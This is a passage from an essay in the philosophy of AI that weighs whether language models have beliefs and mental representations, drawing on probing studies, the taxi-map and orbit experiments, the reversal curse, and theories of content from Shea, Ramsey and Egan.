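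Work on role-play also suggests that models represent truth separately from popular belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used probes on models playing characters from the past. One probe separated claims people of an era believed from claims that were false for that era, and its direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction. The truth probes also transferred from plain text to a chat format, with an AUROC of 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B. But the paper warns that such probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is.

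Uniformity deserves less weight than the other standards. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement, because a state that needed a different decoder for each topic would be little use to researchers. They accept that a model with such states would have beliefs in some sense, and that the same model could count as more uniform with better tools.

Use is the hardest standard to test, because a belief doesn't lead to any particular output on its own. Editing a model's representation of grammatical number should change "is" to "are". But accurate information about the world helps a model both to inform people and to deceive them, so a researcher has to know what the model is doing before predicting the effect of an edit. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark avoided some of this difficulty by asking a model directly whether a statement was true and switching its candidate truth code. If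 the switch makes the answers systematically worse, the code probably affects them.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the standards to states in language models that resemble emotions. The evidence is strongest for use, because altering these states changes behaviour. Coherence has partial support. The states work across different speakers and stories, but that doesn't show that they are uniform across subjects. Accuracy has no direct equivalent for these states, so it is unclear when one would count as mistaken. A state can therefore have large effects on behaviour without being much like a belief.

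### All four standards in one study

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four standards on decoder-only language models, the usual design for chatbots. In these models, each position in the text draws only on itself and earlier positions. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the main list of numbers passed from layer to layer and on individual attention heads. Each layer's attention operation has several heads, and each head combines information from the text in its own proportions.

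| Standard | How they assessed it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probes for truth | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | Calibrated probes, and probes applied across datasets | Moderate |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on diverse data | Truth directions consistent across domains |
| Use | Steering activations along the probes' directions | Behaviour changed reliably |

A probe is calibrated if about 80% of the statements it rates at 0.8 are true, and likewise for other probabilities. The results were especially encouraging for individual heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes, such as beliefs, on some standard accounts. One of these is minimal functionalism, roughly the view that a belief is whatever plays a belief's basic causal role.

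This is the most direct evidence so far that one kind of state can do reasonably well on all four standards. The moderate result for coherence matters most because that standard is closest to Fodor's. An imperfect reasoner with real beliefs would produce such a result, but so would a state that tracks something merely correlated with truth. The result for uniformity shows that one direction can work across many subjects. As with the earlier truth probe trained on every kind of statement, it doesn't show that a probe would work on subjects absent from its training.

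### Premises, distractions and challenges

Reasoning also requires that a judgment about a sentence respond to the premises. If a text says that all of Anna's friends live in Warsaw and that Piotr is one of them, a belief-like state should shift towards treating "Piotr lives in Warsaw" as true. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how truth probes respond to related sentences earlier in the text, and found that the directions the probes read are sensitive to context.

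A model's answers should be sensitive to context only when the context is relevant. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) reports that models can answer a question the same way every time and then change their answer after mild interference from the context. The study also found that answers held up better when the model's answers about related facts fit together, as we would expect if the facts support one another. Training the models to make their beliefs depend less on context reduced errors of this kind on little-known facts by about 30%.

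A model may also switch from "Warsaw" to "Kraków" when a user asks whether it is sure. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard doesn't cover this, because it concerns beliefs at a single time. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) applies a stricter test, taken from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. Suppose the first answer expressed a belief, the challenge was evidence compatible with everything the model believed, and the model updated on it by the rules of probability. Then, given Leitgeb's constraint on how beliefs relate to probabilities, the second answer can't express the opposite belief. So a reversal means that at least one assumption is false, but the experiments don't show which. The model may never have believed the first answer, or it may still believe it but no longer report it.

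### Street maps and orbits

Coherence matters on a larger scale when a model is said to have a map of a city or a theory of how planets move. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York City. The models almost always proposed legal turns, but this is a weak test because a model that always turned left would also do well in a city where nearly every junction allowed left turns.

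Their stricter tests draw on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which says that in a system with a finite number of states, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. A model with a coherent map should therefore accept the same directions after any two routes that reach the same junction and have the same destination. It should accept different directions after routes that reach different junctions, wherever the streets differ. Goldstein and Levinstein report that models that did well on existing tests varied in how coherent their internal models were by these measures.

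Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by a model's routes and found that it contained many streets that don't exist. Replacing about 1% of the turns with other legal ones cut the share of successful trips from nearly all to about two-thirds. Models trained on random routes were much less affected by these detours than models trained on the shortest routes. Similarly, Othello-GPT learned the board better from random games than from championship games.

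Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that such domains tell us much about physical understanding, since the rules of a game or a street grid work like a grammar that allows some sequences and forbids others. A 2025 study by Vafa and others addressed physics directly. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

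F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that had predicted orbits by way of this law should have needed little help to predict forces. Instead, the formula that best described its predictions made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems. The model could still represent where the planets are. Johannes Kepler described their orbits accurately before anyone had a law of gravitation.

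Both studies used small models trained on only one kind of sequence. Large chatbots have also been trained on atlases and physics textbooks, and can state Newton's law and apply it one step at a time, so these failures are weak evidence about them. The failures do show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a coherent model of a domain.

### Facts that work in one direction

The reversal curse is a failure of coherence in large language models. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about many celebrities and their parents. It answered 79% of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" correctly, but only 33% of reversed questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" Models trained on invented facts about invented people showed the same gap, and did no better than chance when a question reversed the order of the training sentence. This suggests that the gap does not arise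 only because texts mention celebrities far more often than their parents.

Pretraining helps to explain why. When a model learns from a sentence that names A and then B, the update raises the probability of B after A, but it need not raise the probability of A after B.

Models can usually reverse a fact if the sentence is in the prompt. The curse therefore mainly affects what a model can retrieve from its weights, and is less of a problem for the claim that activations represent facts once the model has retrieved them. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* similarly treats reversal as a question of access and general use. Researchers have since reduced the gap by also training models on reversed text, and a model that writes out its reasoning may get around the curse by listing possible sons and checking the mother of each. These methods improve the answers, but a model that needs them still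 stores the fact less flexibly than a person who knows that the two descriptions describe the same pair.

### How much incoherence is too much?

Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that human reasoning is patchy too. Most people can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards. Many people think Reno is east of San Diego because Nevada is east of California, but Reno is farther west. We don't conclude from this mistake that they have no beliefs about Reno.

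There must be some limit to how incoherent beliefs can be, though. Donald Davidson held that a "belief" that fits with no others would not be a belief at all. Block explains the limit in terms of roles. If a translation makes someone's thoughts irrational enough, the roles match so badly that the translation has failed. Neither gives a numerical threshold, and there probably isn't one, because the amount of coherence we need depends on the claim. For example, an activation could represent the junction a taxi has reached even if the model has no consistent map of New York.

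The pattern of mistakes is more informative than their number. The mistake about Reno makes sense only if people have beliefs about Reno, Nevada and California and combine them with a rough rule, so it supports the claim that people represent places. The taxi models' mistakes are evidence against a similar claim about the models. A legal detour shouldn't matter much to a model that tracks where the car is, but it would matter to one that tracks which directions usually follow a familiar sequence. The second description fits the taxi models' errors better, though both fit their successes.

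## Cases where the conditions come apart, and how theories combine them

The taxi models fall short mainly on coherence. Whether their activations still represent junctions depends on which conditions a theory requires. The same question is clearer in simpler systems.

### Seven cases

| Case, and what its states might represent | Information | Use | Structure | Selection | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
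| Tree rings: the tree's age | Yes. The number of rings rises with age. | No. Nothing the tree does depends on the count. | A match only. The rings follow the order of the years, but the tree doesn't exploit this. | No. Rings are a by-product of seasonal growth. | No. Rings play no part in reasoning. |
| Simple thermostat: the room's temperature | Yes. A metal strip bends as the room warms. | Yes. The bend switches the heating on or off. | Barely. More bend means more heat, but only one threshold matters. | By design only. An engineer chose the strip because it tracks temperature. | No. The strip has a single effect. |
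| Robot vacuum cleaner with a map: the room's layout | Yes. Sensor readings shape the map. | Yes. The map guides the route. | Yes. The route depends on distances in the map that match distances in the room. | Mostly by design. Engineers chose the mapping software. | Slight. One map serves for both cleaning and returning to the charger. |
| Untrained Othello network: the board | Some. A probe does better than guessing. | No. The predicted moves don't fit the board. | No known match that the network exploits. | No. The weights are random. | No. The predictions follow no rules. |
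| Exact duplicate of a post-trained model, with no history: which capital is in question | Yes, once it processes texts by people, though its weights would be the same if Poland had another capital. | Yes. Edits change its answers just as they change the original's. | Same as the original. | No. The weights are an accident. | Same as the original. |
| Pretrained text-bound model: which capital is in question | Yes, by way of what people write. | Yes, in the models tested. Removing one step changes "Warsaw" to "Poland". | Partly. Some answers depend on a regular relation between countries and capitals. | Disputed. Training may have favoured tracking the facts or only the likely words. | Partial. It often can't reverse a fact it has learned. |
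| The same model after post-training | Yes, by the same route. | Yes, probably through many of the same states. | Probably similar. | A stronger case, where judges or programs rewarded accuracy. | Partial. It may still drop a correct answer when a user challenges it. |

Someone who has learned that trees add one ring a year can count forty-two rings and conclude that the tree is forty-two years old, even if they have never seen a tree with that many rings. Shea (2018) uses this example in *Representation in Cognitive Science* to explain that a correlation is exploitable when it holds in new cases for the same reason as in old ones. Only the person exploits this correlation, so any representation of the tree's age is in the person, not the tree.

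A thermostat uses its information, yet many people find it absurd to say that it represents anything. Requiring a selection history as well may not exclude it. In a comment on a post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune the internal states of an industrial controller until they guide successful behaviour, and that people judge the success in both cases. Shea accepts that a thermostat can represent. He describes one with two sensors, for sunlight and heat, that controls a radiator and an air vent. He holds that its states have content, but that saying so explains little more than listing which inputs cause which outputs.

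The untrained Othello network contains information about the board that it doesn't use. Baker and colleagues distinguish useful information from information in a usable format, and both from information that a system uses. The retina's output contains useful information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process it much further before it is easy to read. A rat in a maze may have easily readable information about wall texture that doesn't help it find food. Information about the board would be useful to the Othello network, and a probe can read some of it, but the network's predictions don't depend on it in the right way.

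The table's last three cases differ mainly in their selection history, so that condition does the most to divide theorists' verdicts on language models.

### The octopus, condition by condition

Goldstein and Levinstein apply the same method to Bender and Koller's thought experiment about an octopus that intercepts messages about a coconut catapult it has never seen. They reach a firm conclusion about only one condition.

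That condition is information. They reason that the octopus carries information about the catapult because it can reliably predict what each person will say about it. In Bender and Koller's original story, the octopus can't make these predictions, but it would still carry some information about the catapult, since the messages depend on the catapult's design and the octopus's internal states depend on the messages.

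They consider the other four unclear:

- **Use.** The octopus might predict replies from its memory of similar conversations, without relying on any state that tracks the catapult. We would have to alter a candidate state, such as one for the length of the throwing arm, and see whether the octopus then expected the coconut to land somewhere else.
- **Structure.** Its states would have to stand in relations that match those between the arm, the rope and the coconut.
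- **Selection.** The catapult is new, so neither evolution nor learning can have favoured a state for tracking it. At best, the octopus has a general ability to model whatever people describe, and this ability gives the new state its function, as the honeybee's dance mechanism does for a dance to an unvisited spot.
- **Coherence.** The octopus would have to reason well about many variations, such as what would happen if the rope snapped.

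Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that it is quite unclear whether the octopus represents the catapult. That seems right, and it limits what the thought experiment can show about language models. Bender and Koller describe the messages and the octopus's replies, but four of the five conditions depend on what happens inside the octopus or how it came to work that way. Researchers can investigate both in a language model.

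### Requiring all the conditions or only some

The strictest theory would require all five conditions, so only states much like beliefs would qualify, and a rat's place cells probably would not. Goldstein and Levinstein avoid choosing a theory by arguing that language models meet every condition. But if the models meet a condition only partly, as with coherence, it remains an open question whether they have representations under any theory that relies on that condition.

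Coelho Mollo and Millière count a state as representing something if it carries information about that thing, has the function of carrying that information, and influences the system because of that information. The third condition excludes tree rings, which carry information that the tree doesn't use. The second makes error possible, since a state can fail to perform its function. A model that often invents facts can therefore still have states that represent the world, provided that training favoured those states because they track it. They make one exception, for logical words. The word "and" doesn't stand for anything in the world, so its meaning may consist entirely of the inferences it supports.

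Yetman leaves out selection history. On this account, a state represents a feature if four conditions hold: it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. These conditions prevent a state from representing everything it is correlated with. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but a driver using the map does nothing related to ink, so the map doesn't represent the printer's stock.

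The two accounts disagree about the duplicate with no history, and they also differ in how far they can specify what a state represents. Yetman's conditions don't determine whether the state behind the answer "Warsaw" represents Poland's capital or the likely next word, because giving that answer is behaviour related to both. Yetman deliberately leaves this question open. A function requirement offers a way to choose between the two contents, by asking which one explains why training kept the state.

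### Several routes to content

Shea's theory, varitel semantics, offers several sets of sufficient conditions for content instead of one set that covers every case. In each, a system relies on either a correlation or a structural correspondence to perform a function. The function can come from natural selection, from learning by feedback, from helping an individual organism survive, or from deliberate design. Each of the eight combinations of relation and function is sufficient for a state to have content, provided the system also produces the function's outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.

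Shea illustrates the theory with a robot that moves along a line. One internal quantity, r, tracks the robot's distance from the start. Another, t, stays fixed. The robot moves according to the difference between them,

δ = t − r

and stops when δ is zero. If t is 10 and the robot is 4 metres from the start, δ is 6, so it drives forward until it reaches 10 metres. Now suppose that t changes at random from time to time until the robot happens to stop at a charger, and that recharging fixes t at its current value. The robot will then return to the charger from anywhere on the line, and it does so because stopping there recharged it before. Reaching the charger has become a function through learning. If a fault makes r too high by 2, the robot stops at 8 metres, and we can explain the failure by saying that r misrepresents its position.

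Shea argues that the theory's ingredients are not an arbitrary list, because they tend to occur together in nature. A mountain chickadee, a small bird that hides food, can find its stores from many starting points and in varied conditions. It has this ability because finding food kept it alive, because the food rewarded its earlier searches, and because evolution favoured birds that found their stores. Knowing that a system has this combination lets us predict a good deal about how it will behave in new circumstances.

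Gradient descent is a form of learning from feedback, so a language model could qualify that way. It could qualify more easily through design. If a company intends its chatbot to give true answers and the chatbot does so robustly, then giving true answers is one of its functions, whatever training selected for. But this function depends on the designers' intentions. Shea accepts that content based on design isn't fully naturalistic, so it doesn't answer Harnad's question of how a system's symbols could have meaning of their own. He also sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states, which may need a different theory, so a model could have content on his account without believing anything.

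### Representation by degree

Robustness and the support for a function both come in degrees. Evolution, learning and survival all support the chickadee's search for food. When a rat learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain, pressing the lever has a function based on learning alone, and may harm the rat. Shea attributes content in both cases, but expects it to explain less in cases like the rat's.

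Goldstein and Levinstein add that there may be no fact about how closely a system's reasoning must resemble ours for the system to count as representing. They also claim that language models do better than Roombas. This is plausible for coherence, since a model can relate Warsaw to rivers, governments and train journeys. It is less obvious for the other conditions, because a robot vacuum cleaner's map depends on the room through its sensors, its route depends on the distances in the map, and a collision can correct the map.

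A single scale of representation would need a way to weigh one condition against another. The duplicate model does better than a frog on coherence but worse on selection, and none of the theories has a rule for trading one off against the other. We can safely say that one system represents more fully than another only if it does at least as well on every condition. Even then, we wouldn't know whether the system's states were about cities or about text.

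### Objections to the whole approach

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey objects that theories like these make it too easy for a state to count as a representation. He asks what the state does that only a representation could do. A rifle's firing pin responds reliably to the trigger, fires the bullet, and is there because it does this, but we can explain all of it by treating the pin as a relay, without saying that it represents the trigger. Ramsey thinks that many supposed representations are also just relays, including some that satisfy Dretske's combination of information and function. By this standard, a "Texas" feature that is activated by mentions of Dallas and makes "Austin" more likely could be just a relay. Othello-GPT's encoded board is a better candidate for a representation, because later layers use it in place of the game to compute which moves are legal.

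Shea replies that the firing pin's movements match the trigger's one for one, so mentioning what the pin represents adds nothing to the explanation. A squirrel, by contrast, can reach a bird feeder from many directions and recover when the wind knocks it off balance. These different movements all lead to the feeder, so a good explanation has to mention the feeder. An activation would likewise be more than a relay if it explained a model's success across many prompts and tasks. This is a reasonable way to meet Ramsey's demand, though researchers would have to show separately that each state explains success in this way.

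In *How to think about mental content* (2014), Frances Egan argues that content is a gloss on a mathematical account. A theory of a mechanism specifies which function it computes, and we add talk of content to help us see how computing that function helps with a task. Suppose a network adds numbers by placing them on a circle. One device could use the network to tell the time and another to choose a compass heading. The mathematics is the same in both, and "hour" and "heading" are labels that suit our purposes. On this view, a fact-checker could say that an activation is about Poland's capital and a linguist could say that it is about the word "Warsaw", and no further fact would make only one of them right.

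Shea replies that a system's setting is also one of its properties, so the setting can make one label correct. Wu adds that even if content is a matter of interpretation, we still have to explain what makes some systems eligible for it. Both points are good, but Egan's view is more appealing for language models than for frogs, because frogs live among flies, while developers can put the same weights into a chatbot, a search engine or a robot.

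Other philosophers ground content in conscious experience. This idea is attractive partly because physical theories have trouble assigning a state a single content. Causes and correlations may not determine whether a state is about zebras or about text about zebras, but a person picturing a zebra seems to know which they have in mind. If experience determines content, a model without experience has no content of its own, and no probe or edit could show otherwise.

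The main difficulty for this view is that unconscious states also seem to represent. In experiments that Shea describes, researchers moved a target while people were reaching for it, but did so during an eye movement so that people didn't notice. Their hands still went to the new position. The natural explanation is that an unconscious state in the brain represented where the target was. A defender of the experience-based view has to say that this state isn't a representation, or that it has content only because it belongs to a conscious person.

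Some theories explain experience in terms of content, rather than the other way round. In David Rosenthal's theory, colour experiences form a network in which red is more similar to orange than to yellow. Goldstein and Levinstein think language models may meet this condition. Meeting it would satisfy at most one requirement for colour experience, and isn't evidence that the models have such experience.

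Without searching for internal vehicles, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) argue that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. There is a good case for starting there. People knew that their friends had beliefs long before anyone had examined a brain, and we are surer of this than of any theory of content. If a chatbot tells us that Warsaw is Poland's capital, plans a trip there and corrects our mistakes about it, it seems unfair to demand evidence from its activations when we don't demand evidence from each other's brains. This approach also treats the chatbot's belief as being about Poland from the start, because the question was about Poland.

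But we know more about other people than their answers. They have brains and childhoods like ours, so similar behaviour probably has similar causes. Behaviour alone can mislead, as it did with the taxi models, which gave good directions until detours exposed how badly their routes fitted together. Vehicles also explain how errors spread, which a summary of behaviour doesn't. If a model has one state for the country under discussion, and that state is wrong, its answers about the capital, the currency and the language should go wrong together, while anything it computed earlier should be unaffected. Cappelen and Dever could still be right that some models have beliefs, but that wouldn't tell us whether any particular activation represents Warsaw.

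### Content that matches no human concept

All these tests begin with a concept that people already have, such as a capital city or a square on a board. If models have "alien" contents, as Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest they might, it is unclear how anyone would find them. An alien content would have to meet the standards they set for a theory of content for neural networks: the theory should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how error is possible, identify the vehicles and predict the effects of interventions.

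An ordinary probe finds only the property researchers trained it to look for, so it can't be the starting point. Sparse autoencoders don't have this limit, but whoever labels their directions will tend to choose a familiar description.

Suppose a direction is active for Warsaw, Indiana, for a politician's less famous brother and for a medicine whose name resembles a better-known one. A researcher might guess that it marks things people are likely to confuse with something more prominent. We have no single word for that category, but the researcher could test the guess by inventing a town, giving it a famous namesake in the prompt and checking whether the direction becomes active. If the guess is right, increasing the direction's activity should also make the model add clarifications, such as which Warsaw it means, and reducing it should make the model confuse the less prominent thing with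 the better-known one. If the direction were active for a town that nobody could confuse with anything, it would be misrepresenting that town.

Some contents might be too complicated to state in a sentence, but researchers could try to specify them with a formula or a program. The specification would have to be independent of the state itself. If researchers define the content as whatever activates the direction, the direction can never misrepresent anything, and the disjunction problem returns. They would need a rule, fixed in advance, that sometimes doesn't match the activation, and evidence that the model does worse at its task when the two don't match.
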